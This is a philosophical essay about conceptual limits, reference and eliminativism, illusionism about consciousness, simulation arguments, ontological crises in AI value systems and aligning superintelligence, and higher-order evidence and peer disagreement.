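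### People with a mental age of nine

Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by describing people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can think and talk, and they know a lot about the world, but they can never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everybody were like this, Gödel's theorem would still be true, although nobody could think of it. If one of these people suspected that there were truths none of them could grasp, he would be right, even though he couldn't give an example. Nagel thinks we are probably in the same position.

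Davidson could reply that we share many concepts with these people. Their language translates into part of ours, and we agree with them about everyday things such as dogs and dinner. Nagel's case therefore isn't an example of a wholly alien scheme. But it shows that there can be truths a thinker has no way to express, which is all that sublime deference requires.

It also reveals a gap in Davidson's argument. Translation works in only one direction here, because their language can express only part of what ours can. Davidson says he will ignore such asymmetries. But a far more capable mind would probably have the same advantage over us, with a language that contained ours or something close to it. It could understand us, agree with most of what we said, and know a great deal that we could never understand.

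Being unable to conceive of something is different from being wrong about it. A boy who has never heard of relativity has no false beliefs about it, and he can still be right that his bicycle is in the garage. Reynolds allows for this when he says an interpreter may know a lot about a topic on which its subject has no beliefs. A more capable mind could therefore find that we know almost nothing without finding that most of our beliefs are false.

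### What we could never conceive of

McGinn argues that human beings have a limit of this kind. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to an understanding of it. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat can't, and we may be able to understand things that a monkey can't. McGinn thinks that we are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. When we look inward, we find experiences but not the brain, and when we study the brain, we find only things that take up space. He thinks neither method could ever show us how the two are linked, although another kind of mind might find the link quite ordinary.

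Daniel Dennett objects to comparing us with monkeys. A monkey can't understand electrons, but it can't understand questions about them either, so it isn't puzzled. We do understand the question about consciousness, which Dennett thinks gives us reason to hope we could understand an answer. But someone can understand a question without being able to understand every answer to it, as with sulfur and the earth's core. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry point out that people also overcome mental limits with tools. Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but physicists can use equations to describe it and predict what it does.

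Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks whether understanding reality requires other things that are as basic as questions and answers but that we can't conceive of. A paramecium, which is a single-celled organism, can't conceive of what a question is, and we might have a similar limitation. He doesn't mean facts that we can easily conceive of but can't find out, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had.

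Wolpert suspects such a limit partly because brains use a lot of energy, so evolution shouldn't give a species much more intelligence than it needs to survive. He also notes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, just like human language. It would be lucky if the kind of communication we evolved around campfires could also express everything about reality. Scent trails might seem just as adequate to ants. Tools have greatly extended our abilities, but he isn't sure they have given us any new kinds of ability.

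He gives a statistical argument too. Every other species that has lived on Earth lacks some ability that it would need to understand reality fully. By a rule due to Laplace, if all of the first n cases have some feature, the probability that the next one has it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After a billion species, this is almost 1, so it seems almost certain that we lack something too. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. The same rule would also make it almost certain that we can't do algebra, because none of those species could. We already know that we are unusual in the respect that matters. The evolutionary argument is more convincing, but it supports only the claim that we probably have some limit, and doesn't help us locate it.

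### Do missing concepts count against the ones we have?

Wolpert notices that his doubts apply to his own essay, which is also a finite string of symbols. Some aspect of reality, beyond anything he can express, may defeat his argument. He replies that this possibility alone is no reason to disbelieve the argument. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance that a lion will appear beside you on the sofa, but physicists don't act as if one will.

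A comparison he uses for another purpose supports this reply. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. If you add one of these truths as an axiom, you get a stronger system, which still leaves other truths unproved. You can repeat this forever, and each system will prove everything the earlier ones did, along with things they couldn't. Someone using the first system has missed infinitely many truths, but this gives her no reason to doubt the theorems she has.

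Better concepts don't always leave the old beliefs in place like this. A man who can't distinguish red from green may wrongly believe that two apples are the same colour because he is missing a distinction. Before Einstein, people who thought that two distant events were simultaneous didn't know that this could depend on the observer's motion. Darwin's theory of heredity was wrong because he had missed a possibility.

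So missing concepts give us the most reason to doubt beliefs that are true only if there is nothing else to consider. These include beliefs that two things are the same in every way that matters, that a list of explanations is complete, or that a question has the same answer from every point of view. The man has less reason to doubt that the apples are round, because he can check their shape without seeing their colour.

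The woman's belief that injured fish stop eating doesn't depend on her having thought of every possible kind of mind. But if she concludes that they must be conscious because nothing else could explain their behaviour, she needs some reason to think she would have thought of the other explanations. A mind with more concepts might have many explanations that she couldn't understand.

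## What if they would drop the concept instead of denying the belief?

The woman who believes that fish are conscious thinks there is a 40% chance that a far more capable mind would have dropped the concept of consciousness. She needs a value for c, her credence that fish are conscious supposing the mind has dropped the concept, but she can't find one until she asks why the mind dropped it. People call something illusory when it doesn't exist, when it exists but isn't what it seems, and sometimes when they only mean that the idea is clumsy.

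### Phlogiston, temperature and fish

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning objects gave off a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle in a sealed jar went out because the air could hold no more of it. Later chemists found that burning uses up oxygen and concluded that there was no phlogiston, which is an example of elimination. If the later chemists were right, "this candle is releasing phlogiston" is false, and so is every other belief that phlogiston is present somewhere. But the earlier chemists were right that the candle would go out, and anybody can say so without the concept.

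People have also been wrong about heat, which many of them took to be a fluid. Physicists now explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. In a simple gas, the average energy with which a molecule moves about is

(3/2)kT

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. This is reduction, and it leaves most ordinary beliefs about temperature true. A cook in 1750 who said that the soup was hotter than the salad was right, whatever she thought heat was. Beliefs about rocks survived the discovery of particles in the same way.

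People can also deliberately replace a concept with a more useful one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, and one of his examples was the word "fish". People once used it for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because the remaining animals have much more in common. Carnap wanted a new concept to be usable in most of the cases where people had used the old one, but also to be more exact and to appear in a larger number of general laws. When concepts met these requirements equally well, he preferred the simpler one. He thought a replacement could be better or worse for its purpose, but not true or false.

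A sailor who called a whale a fish, in the old sense of the word, was saying something true about whales. Zoologists have no use for that sense, and the sentence is false in theirs.

If the mind eliminated consciousness, c would be 0. If it reduced consciousness to some process in the brain, it could still say whether fish have that process, so c would depend on what she expects it to find, and might be 0.9. Suppose she thinks reduction has a 60% chance and elimination 40%, if the mind drops the concept at all. Then c is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.54. With her earlier figures for the other cases, her credence that fish are conscious should be

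0.5 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.54

which is about 0.71.

Replacement is harder to include in the sum. The mind might use one concept for animals that keep track of their own states and another for animals whose injuries affect everything they do, and say that only the second applies to fish. She would then have to decide which one she had been asking about, though she may never have distinguished them.

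### How wrong can you be about something that exists?

It isn't obvious why chemists should have given up phlogiston but kept temperature, when people had been badly wrong about both. One explanation is that a word refers to whatever does enough of what people say it does. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, describes a method for spelling this out, which goes back to Frank Ramsey. Take everything a theory says about mass and write it as T(mass). Then remove the word "mass" and say only that some property does all this:

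∃φ T(φ)

Here ∃φ means "there is some property φ such that". Taken literally, this would mean that mass doesn't exist if the theory contains even one mistake. Chalmers therefore finds it more plausible that the meaning of "mass" depends only on a core of the theory, C, so that mass is whatever property makes C(φ) true.

The core claims about temperature might include that thermometers respond to it and that heat flows from higher temperatures to lower ones. In a gas, the energy of the molecules fits these claims. The core claims about phlogiston would surely include that everything that burns contains it and loses it by burning, and no substance fits that description.

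A causal theory like the one behind Davidson's argument lets a word refer to whatever causes people to use it. In its crudest form, this theory would imply that "phlogiston" refers to something. Chalmers says that the removal of oxygen may have caused people to talk about phlogiston, but that they weren't referring to the removal of oxygen. A causal theory therefore needs further conditions, and it is hard to specify them without first deciding which words refer.

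Philip Kitcher thinks the same phrase can refer to something on some occasions and not on others. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned very brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was ordinary air without its phlogiston. On Kitcher's account, when Priestley breathed some and reported that his chest felt light afterwards, he was talking about oxygen, and what he said was true. But when he used the phrase to mean whatever is left after air loses its phlogiston, it didn't refer to anything, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

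The word "conscious" may work like this too. When the woman says that a friend who fainted is conscious again, she may be referring to a state that doctors can test for. But when she wonders what it is like to be a fish, she may be using a description that nothing fits.

Stephen Stich once argued that science might show that there are no beliefs, because our everyday theory of them is so badly wrong. He later doubted that a theory of reference could settle the question. If the word "belief" refers only to what fits a description, a bad enough theory would mean that there are no beliefs. If it refers to whatever causes us to use it, the same evidence would mean only that we are wrong about what beliefs are like. To choose between these conclusions, we would need to know which theory of reference is correct, and Stich found it unclear what would make one correct, or why it should matter so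 much. Physicists kept the word "atom" after splitting atoms, although it comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". They could have said instead that there were no atoms and still made the same predictions.

So two far more capable minds could agree about every process in a fish's brain, yet one might say they had explained consciousness and the other that they had dropped the concept. The woman would learn more by asking which of her beliefs she could restate in their terms and which she would have to give up.

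### Tables made of bits

Suppose you learn that you have always lived in a computer simulation. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that tables would still exist and you would have learned what they are made of, even though the discovery seems to imply that you have never sat at one.

He starts with three discoveries that seem harmless. First, suppose physicists find that quarks and electrons are made of bits governed by an algorithm. Electrons would still exist, just as molecules exist even though they consist of smaller things. Next, suppose that beings outside our space and time created the physical world. Many people already believe this about God without doubting that their tables exist. Finally, suppose that your mind is outside physical space and exchanges signals with your body, roughly as Descartes thought. You would still have a body and a table. But if you accept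 all three claims and add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, you have described a lifelong simulation.

One objection is that a simulation isn't the real thing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anybody wet. Chalmers replies that a computation detailed enough to simulate all of physics has an element for every particle, and that these elements change as the particles would. If such a computation could underlie a real physical world, it shouldn't matter who built it or why. To underlie your world, the computation must also cause your experiences in the right way, so a simulation that nobody is connected to doesn't qualify.

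Some of your beliefs would still be false, such as the belief that electrons are fundamental. More would be false if somebody had connected you only yesterday, because you would be wrong about where you were, like the man in Sosa's kitchen example. Chalmers also thinks more of your beliefs would be false if you were in the situation of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who unknowingly lives on a set among actors. Truman is right that there are chairs in front of him but wrong about a great deal further away.

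Gaultier (2023) suggests that Chalmers's argument supports more beliefs than he intends. If his reasons show that a simulated person's ordinary beliefs are true, they also show that her beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality are true, although she might still be ignorant of that nature. Chalmers needs a reason why the meaning of "table" adapts to what is really there and the meaning of "fundamental" doesn't.

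Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, finds a similar difficulty with everyday words. Suppose your brain is in a vat in Tucson, a desert city, while you seem to be somewhere green. You think, "I am not in Tucson", and Chalmers can say it's true, because your word "Tucson" refers to a simulated place. But then you think, "I am not in a desert city." Words like "desert" and "city" don't seem to be tied to particular examples, so they may mean the same inside the simulation as outside it. If so, your belief is true of the simulated place and apparently false of the place where your brain is. Chalmers could reply that you aren't where your brain is. He makes a similar point about a disembodied mind. An angel might see that the mind was getting no sun, but would be wrong to conclude that the person wasn't outside in the sun.

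The most serious objection concerns space. A table has a shape and stands somewhere, but there may be nothing table-shaped inside the computer. Chalmers's argument works only if distance is whatever relation has the right causes and effects. *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* objects that distance obeys necessary truths that other relations with the same causes and effects need not obey. One plausible example is that going from A to C by way of B can't be shorter than going straight there:

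d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

A programmer can store numbers that follow this rule, but she could also have stored numbers that break it. If real distances can't break the rule, the stored numbers aren't distances, and nobody in the simulation has ever been two metres from a table.

Chalmers replies that we have no direct grasp of what distance is in itself. We think of it as whatever causes our experiences of things being near or far. Physicists take seriously the idea that space arises from something that isn't spatial, and if they confirmed it, they wouldn't say that space doesn't exist. A critic could accept this example and still insist that whatever underlies space must guarantee the rule, not merely happen to follow it.

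This looks like a dispute about what is core to the concept of distance. Even if the critic is right, people in the simulation would lose less than it seems. Strictly speaking, they could no longer say that a table is two metres away, but they would still know which table will fit through the door.

### What would illusionists take away?

Chalmers doesn't think every concept can adapt in this way. The concepts of water, hair and electrons leave open what those things turn out to be, but he thinks we grasp more directly what it takes for something to be an experience or a cause. If he is right about experience, a more capable mind couldn't save the concept just by finding something else that plays the same role.

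Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, argues that Chalmers's approach can't secure our knowledge of other minds, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it can. If something in a simulation does everything we can observe a train doing, that may be enough to make it a train. But something could do everything we can observe a friend doing without feeling anything. Without knowledge of other minds, we would also lose much of what we think we know about politics, art and religion, since most of it concerns what people think and want.

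Illusionists about consciousness, such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, think that part of our idea of experience applies to nothing. They deny that experiences have the special "phenomenal" qualities that seem to make up what it is like to see red or be in pain, and seem impossible to capture in any description of the brain. They think the brain misrepresents its own states as having these qualities. They still accept that people are sometimes awake, that they notice injuries and badly want them to stop, and that they can tell red from green.

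The usual objection to illusionism is that if you seem to be in pain, you are in pain, whereas a rabbit can seem to vanish without vanishing. Illusionists answer that "seem" here means only that your brain represents you as having a state with a certain quality, which it can do even when no state has that quality. They still have to explain why even people who accept the theory can't stop making the mistake.

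Illusionism combines two of the fates by eliminating phenomenal qualities while expecting science to explain the rest of what we call consciousness in other terms. An illusionist can say that there are no pains, or that pains exist but aren't what we thought, depending on whether phenomenal qualities are core to the concept of pain.

If illusionism is true and the woman means that fish have phenomenal qualities, her belief is false, but so is the same belief about people. She could still believe that fish resemble us in whatever way makes it bad for us to be injured, and the evidence from painkillers would bear on that as much as before. So if she hears that a far more capable mind has rejected phenomenal consciousness, she shouldn't conclude that what happens to fish doesn't matter.

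### A mind with no use for "I"

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, argues that an artificial mind could be free of our metaphysical ideas about the self and its private inner world. He thinks we acquire these ideas once we can tell how things seem from how they are. We can then imagine that everything is a deception, in which case we can be certain only of the "I" who is imagining it. This "I" seems cut off from the rest of the world, so we ask how it relates to the brain. McGinn thinks we can't answer because we can't form the right concepts, while Shanahan blames a habit of thinking that there must be a fact of the matter.

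To imagine a mind without the habit, Shanahan adapts an example from the philosopher John Campbell, in which intelligent creatures regularly split in two and merge with one another, keeping their memories. Between these events they stay separate long enough to follow a train of thought. They can do science and, like Descartes, wonder whether the world is a deception. But Shanahan expects them to conclude only "there is thought", where Descartes concluded "I think, therefore I am". Software might live like this more easily than animals could, since copying and joining pieces of memory is easier on a computer.

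Shanahan doesn't dispute the everyday distinction between oneself and others. A mind of this kind could still tell its own body from yours. But it would have no use for questions like "If somebody scans my brain and runs the copy on a computer, will I survive?" Most of us feel that the answer must be yes or no, even when we know everything that will happen to the brain and the copy.

Shanahan thinks it is wrong to insist that there is a fact about what the self is, and equally wrong to insist that there isn't, so his view is not that "the self is an illusion". He wants people to stop asking what the self is, which he compares to the Buddha's refusal to answer metaphysical questions. In that case, a belief such as "I would survive" answers a question that the better mind doesn't ask, so it is neither true nor false under some new description.

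The example gives us limited reason to follow that mind. Creatures that keep splitting and merging may have no use for our idea of a self because it doesn't fit their lives, just as people who live in the tropics may have no use for a word for slush. That wouldn't make it a bad idea for creatures who each have one body and stay in it. Shanahan would have a stronger argument if he could show that the idea confuses us too. To show this, he relies on philosophers' long failure to agree about consciousness, but they may have failed for some other reason, such as the one McGinn gives.

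### Wanting something that isn't in the new picture

Someone who stops believing in phlogiston can simply use the new chemistry. It is more awkward to lose a concept that you use to define your goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose programmers tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, and who define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined objects. Its model of the world is now better, but its goal may no longer refer to anything in that model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

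He proposes translating the new model back into the old one. In his test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A program looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets either model stand in for the other as well as possible. To test a pair, it takes a square in the new model, translates it into the old one, works out what a step to the right would do there, and translates the result back. That result should be close to what the new model predicts. The translation should also preserve what the agent would see. The program starts with random translations and keeps adjusting them to reduce the mismatch. De Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result.

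To find the value of a new square s, the agent averages the values U of the old squares o, weighted by how strongly the translation φ links each of them to s:

new value of s = Σ φ(o given s) × U(o)

The last column of this table adds a second goal, under which each old square is worth one point more than the square to its left.

| New square | Old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
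|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With the original goal, the agent should stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The new middle square has no counterpart, so its value is halfway between those of its neighbours.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also can't recognise elimination. For every state in the new model, it produces probabilities over the old states that add up to 1, so it always finds something for the old goal to be about. If an agent wanted to please ghosts and then adopted a model without any, the program would still look for the nearest match.

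Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general policy "rescuing the utility function", where a utility function measures how much an agent values each outcome. If something you value turns out to consist of other things, you should identify it in the new account and keep valuing it. This is clearly right for reductions. Someone who likes a warm house shouldn't stop heating it when she learns that heat isn't a fluid.

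It is less clear what to keep when you drop a concept. Suppose a man leaves food out every evening for his grandmother's ghost, and then stops believing in ghosts. If he did it to honour her memory, he can carry on, but if he did it so that she wouldn't go hungry, he no longer has a reason to. He may never have asked himself which it was, and a far more capable mind that knew everything about him might find that nothing in his past settles it, in which case he would have to choose.

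The woman would face the same choice if she avoided eating fish because she thought they were conscious, and the mind had replaced "conscious" with two concepts, only one of which applied to fish. The mind could tell her exactly how a fish differs from a dog, but she would still have to decide whether that difference matters to her.

### What would ants want from us?

Even if an old concept still applies to everything it used to, it may not help with new possibilities. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer raises this problem for people who hope to align a superintelligence, which means getting it to do what humans want, as humans understand it. He expects such a mind to have options that no human could have thought of. He can't give an example of one, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them.

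In one version, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants so that there are more to kill. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is. In another version, the humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognise. They can steer an ant infected with a deadly fungus away from its colony, but they can't develop a drug against the fungus, so many colonies collapse.

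The humans might instead treat the ants' most important concepts as sacred. They would colonise the galaxy to protect the ants but leave the ants themselves on Earth. An ant hill in space would need a slightly different design, and nobody would be allowed to alter the Ant Hill. The ants might have liked to live on other planets, but they had never needed to distinguish what they cared about in an ant hill from how ant hills happened to be.

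In Conitzer's last version, a council works out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Council members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts the question has an answer. An ant that could understand relativity would be so different from an actual ant that we might learn little from its wishes about what ants want.

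This is a harder problem than de Blanc's corridor. The extra square lay between two squares that the agent already cared about, so it was easy to guess a value for it. We can't guess how an ant should value space travel in the same way, because space travel doesn't lie between any two things that an ant cares about.

But people can ask about what they don't understand, which an ant, like Dennett's monkey, can't do, and this may weaken the analogy. People can also state general wishes, such as that nobody should deceive them. Conitzer considers whether, with enough effort and help, we could understand a superintelligence's proposals well enough to have a say. He sees no reason to be confident that we could, and points out that after a century people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. Yet physicists can use the theory, just as they can use curved space-time without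 picturing it. Similarly, someone could have a reasonable opinion about an option she only partly understood if the superintelligence could tell her truthfully how that option would affect the things she already cares about.

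## When does doubt become a ground for dropping a belief?

A steward counts the chairs in a hall twice and gets 212 both times. She knows she could have made the same mistake twice, but she still believes there are 212 chairs, and she should. If she then learned that she had a high fever while counting, she would have a more serious kind of doubt. A person can admit that a belief may be mistaken without starting to give it up, but the two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse because people say "I have my doubts" in both cases.

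### What each step needs

To recognise that a belief may be mistaken, you only need to know that you sometimes make mistakes. Your credence already allows for that, so you can go on believing as before.

To have reason to be less confident, you need evidence against the belief. How far your confidence should fall depends on how much more likely the evidence was if the belief is false than if it is true. The sum is easiest with odds, where a credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1:

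new odds = old odds × P(E | belief is true) / P(E | belief is false)

| How likely the evidence is if the belief is false, compared with if it is true | New credence, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.90 |
| Twice as likely | 0.82 |
| 9 times as likely | 0.50 |
| 81 times as likely | 0.10 |

Suppose your confidence in a belief is 0.9, and you then get evidence that is twice as likely if you are wrong. Your confidence should fall to about 0.82, but you would normally still hold the belief. You have reason to suspend judgement only when the evidence leaves the question open. *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (Everett, 2015) notes that there is no exact point at which this happens.

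To replace a belief with another, you need evidence that favours the new one. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.9 that the gardener stole a painting, and 0.01 for each of the ten other people in the house. She then discovers that the gardener was in hospital that night. Her credence for each of the others rises to 0.1. She has to stop believing that the gardener did it, but she doesn't have enough evidence to believe that any particular one of the others did.

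Someone who expects better minds to drop one of her concepts is usually worse off than this detective, who has a list of suspects, because she has no list of concepts that might replace hers.

### Does doubt need a reason?

In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attacked Descartes's plan to begin philosophy by doubting everything. Peirce thought we have to begin with the beliefs we actually have, and can't get rid of them by announcing that we doubt them. He told philosophers not to pretend to doubt what they really believe. Someone may later find, through study, a positive reason to doubt a belief she started with, but then she doubts it for that reason and not because of a general policy.

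Peirce also described real doubt as an uneasy state that makes people inquire, but unease is a poor test of whether someone ought to doubt. A man may have excellent reasons to doubt his prejudices without ever having felt uneasy about them, and an anxious person may still feel uneasy about whether she locked the door after checking it four times. Peirce's point about positive reasons is more useful, because people can ask whether they have such a reason regardless of how they feel.

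Isaac Levi, who developed Peirce's ideas in the twentieth century, thought that a person can be certain of something and still hold it open to correction. If you fully believe that there is milk in the fridge, you don't treat its absence as a serious possibility when you plan breakfast. But you can admit that you might later have a good reason to change your mind. You might look in the fridge and see no milk, so that your beliefs contradict each other. Or somebody might propose a theory that conflicts with your beliefs but would explain so much that it deserves a fair hearing. You then stop assuming that the theory is false, so that you can test it without prejudging the result.

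Under Bayes's rule, no evidence can lower a credence of exactly 1, so Levi's account needs other rules for dropping a belief. The account does explain how someone can be open-minded without being slightly unsure of everything. It also implies that a rival theory can be a reason to reopen a question before there is any evidence against the old belief, though only once someone has thought of that theory.

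In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman defended a principle of conservatism, on which you may keep a belief unless you have a special reason to give it up. You probably believe that Lima is the capital of Peru, but you may not remember how you learned it. If you had to give up every belief whose original reasons you had forgotten, you would lose most of what you know. Harman thinks you should drop a belief when you come to think your reasons for it were no good, for example if you discover that you learned your capitals from an atlas full of errors.

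Conservatism also protects bad beliefs. A man who heard a false rumour years ago, and has forgotten that it was a rumour, may keep believing it until something goes wrong. This is a real drawback, but if he had to drop every belief whose source he had forgotten, he would also lose true ones, such as that Lima is the capital of Peru.

Katia Vavova draws a related distinction between having no independent reason to think our moral beliefs are right and having good reason to think they are wrong. She is discussing whether evolution undermines these beliefs. Some philosophers argue that evolution gave us these beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true. If lacking independent support were enough to defeat a belief, we would have to give up nearly all our beliefs, since we couldn't show that even our senses are reliable without relying on what we have learned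 through them. Good reason to think we are wrong is a much more serious challenge.

The woman who believes that fish are conscious can't defend her views about minds without relying on some of them. By Vavova's standard, this alone doesn't oblige her to give them up. A record showing that people are usually wrong about such things would be a ground for dropping her views.

### When the evidence is about you

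Higher-order evidence can give you a good reason to think you are wrong without adding any information about the question itself. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the example of a professor who reads a study showing that professors greatly overrate their own teaching.

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) describes a hospital doctor much like the sleepless detective. She diagnoses a patient and then hears that she has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen thinks she should be less confident in her diagnosis until she has carefully rechecked it. Few people would disagree, since she may well have made a mistake. He also discusses a harder case, in which the person hasn't made a mistake.

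A volunteer in an experiment is given a practice question. She is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and is asked whether it must be true that he is fierce, that he isn't fierce, that he is a bull, or that he isn't a bull. She correctly concludes that only the last must be true. The experimenters then tell her that they put a drug in her coffee. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, although they feel normal and are often extremely confident. She is immune to it but doesn't know that.

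Christensen thinks she should become much less confident of her answer, even though her reasoning was perfect. Based only on what she knows about the drug, the chance that she is right is about 20%. Yet the facts about Ferdinand are not in doubt, and they still prove her answer. She has to set aside some of her reasons because she can't trust herself to judge them, even though they are as strong as before. A friend who hadn't taken the drug could look at the same puzzle and be certain of the same answer.

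The drug doesn't give her a reason to believe any of the other answers. If she now decided that Ferdinand must be fierce, she would be relying on the same reasoning she has just learned to distrust.

This kind of evidence can also produce a mismatch between what you expect now and what you should believe later. Suppose a scientist will get an experiment's result on Monday. On Sunday she can see that a positive result would strongly support her hypothesis, even if somebody drugged her at breakfast on Monday. But if she gets that result and hears that somebody has drugged her, she shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis. So on Sunday she can predict that, in that case, her Monday self would reasonably have too little confidence in a hypothesis that was probably true. She shouldn't lower her confidence in advance because of this forecast, as she would if the averaging rule applied to it.

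### Does the original evidence still count?

Christensen says that we must set our reasons aside at least to some extent. The Equal Weight View says that when two peers disagree, each should give both opinions the same weight. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that on this view the peers' original evidence no longer matters once they have formed their opinions.

Suppose the evidence for some claim supports a credence of only 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they give their opinions equal weight, they should both move to 0.8. Before they met, both were unreasonably confident. It seems far too easy for them to become reasonable just by comparing opinions, when both have only the same weak evidence.

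Kelly argues that what we should believe depends on both the original evidence and other people's opinions. He imagines a mathematician who finds a genuine proof of a famous conjecture. A colleague examines it carefully and says it doesn't work. Kelly thinks this should lower her confidence only a little, because a genuine proof that she has understood is about as strong as evidence gets. She then asks others, one at a time and without letting them influence each other, and they all reject it. By the end, it would be unreasonable for her to remain almost certain.

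If enough people give their opinions independently, those opinions can outweigh nearly everything else. Kelly even accepts that a large group whose members all independently made the same mistake could reasonably believe their conclusion. In his 2005 paper, he doubted that someone's opinion could add anything once you had all the evidence behind it. He now thinks it usually does, because it is evidence about whether you have read the other evidence correctly.

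Kelly's view is hard to apply to one's own reasoning. The mathematician should lose only a little confidence if her proof is sound, but she and her colleague disagree about whether it is. If she had made a mistake, she might feel just as sure. Kelly replies that good and bad reasoning can feel the same without justifying a belief equally well. That seems right, but it doesn't help the mathematician tell which kind hers is. She can at least ask how easily she could have missed a mistake. Missing one is easier in a proof of 200 pages than in one of ten lines, so her own reading of the short proof should count for more.

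### The climber who was right

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, gives the example of a climber in the Himalayas who is about to lower herself down a long drop. She has gone over her reasoning several times to make sure her anchor is sound and her rope is long enough. She then gets evidence that she may have mild hypoxia, like the pilot on her way to Hawaii. Many philosophers would say she is no longer justified in believing that the anchor is safe, even if her reasoning was faultless.

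Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this verdict leads to a conflict between rules. One good rule might require the climber to believe what her careful checks support, while another requires her to suspend judgement when she has evidence that her reasoning is faulty. She can't follow both. Lasonen-Aarnio finds problems with combining the rules into a master rule, with ranking them, and with accepting that sometimes nobody can do everything right.

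Part of the difficulty is that you can have evidence that you are bad at following whatever rule you are given. Suppose the right way to respond to new evidence is to use Bayes's rule, and you learn that a drug has probably made you bad at using it. You ought to use Bayes's rule to take the drug into account, but then you have reason to distrust the result. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be justified even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't.

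Philosophers have not generally accepted this conclusion. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, agrees that this sort of defeat needs defending but says that her main argument does not apply to some theories of it.

Whoever is right, the climber should check her anchor again. Even if her belief is justified, ignoring warnings about hypoxia is a bad habit, because climbers who have it will also ignore the warnings when they have made a mistake. The dispute matters more for how we judge someone who was right all along than for what the climber should do next.

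### Is disagreement a special case?

In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) argues that critics have blamed conciliationism for problems that have little to do with disagreement. Besides a definition of peers, he finds three claims in the view. The first is that when peers disagree, neither may dismiss the other by repeating the reasoning in dispute. The second is that they should give both opinions equal weight. The third is that evidence of your own unreliability should affect the belief itself, not only your opinion of how well you have reasoned.

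Justin thinks many of the best-known objections target the last claim, which applies to tired doctors and drugged volunteers as much as to peers who disagree. If the doctor should lose confidence because she has been awake for 36 hours, it is hard to see why she could ignore an equally good doctor who had reached a different diagnosis. Kelly could reply that he objects to how much weight conciliationists give this evidence, and Justin deliberately leaves open how much weight it should get.

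In Justin's main example, you and Rory are copy-editors who check the same article. You find 76 mistakes and Rory finds 70. In the past, you have both been right 80% of the time and both been wrong, with the same answer, 10% of the time. You disagreed in the other 10%, and each of you was right in half of those cases. So the chance that you are right is 85% before you hear from Rory, and it falls to 50% once you learn that Rory disagrees. This drop quantifies Christensen's contrast between possible and actual disagreement.

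Conciliationism also seems to undermine itself, since philosophers who are peers disagree about it. If disagreement requires them to suspend judgement, conciliationists must stop believing their own view. Justin replies that they could average all the peers' credences instead. Suppose eight philosophers give the view a credence of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. The average is 0.74, which might be enough for belief. So the view needn't always defeat itself, but whether it currently does depends on how many philosophers reject it and how confident they are. Justin says it is still an open question whether evidence about our reliability should change our beliefs in this way.

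### Betting on a theory and working on it

Everett and his brother compete at working out square roots in their heads. They take a number between 1 and 10,000, and whoever is closest after 30 seconds wins. They are evenly matched, so when their answers differ, Everett suspends judgement until they check. He also argues about philosophy with an old friend, and he thinks they are about equally likely to be right. But when they disagree, Everett goes on believing that he is right.

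Everett explains this with two principles. Under the principle of probability, you believe whatever is most likely on all your evidence, including what other people think. Under the principle of autonomy, you rely only on evidence and arguments you have judged for yourself, and ignore the mere probability that somebody else is right. Everett thinks both are rational. If you have to bet your life on something, you should follow the principle of probability. But philosophers and scientists who always did so would stop developing unpopular theories, and would hold opinions they couldn't explain.

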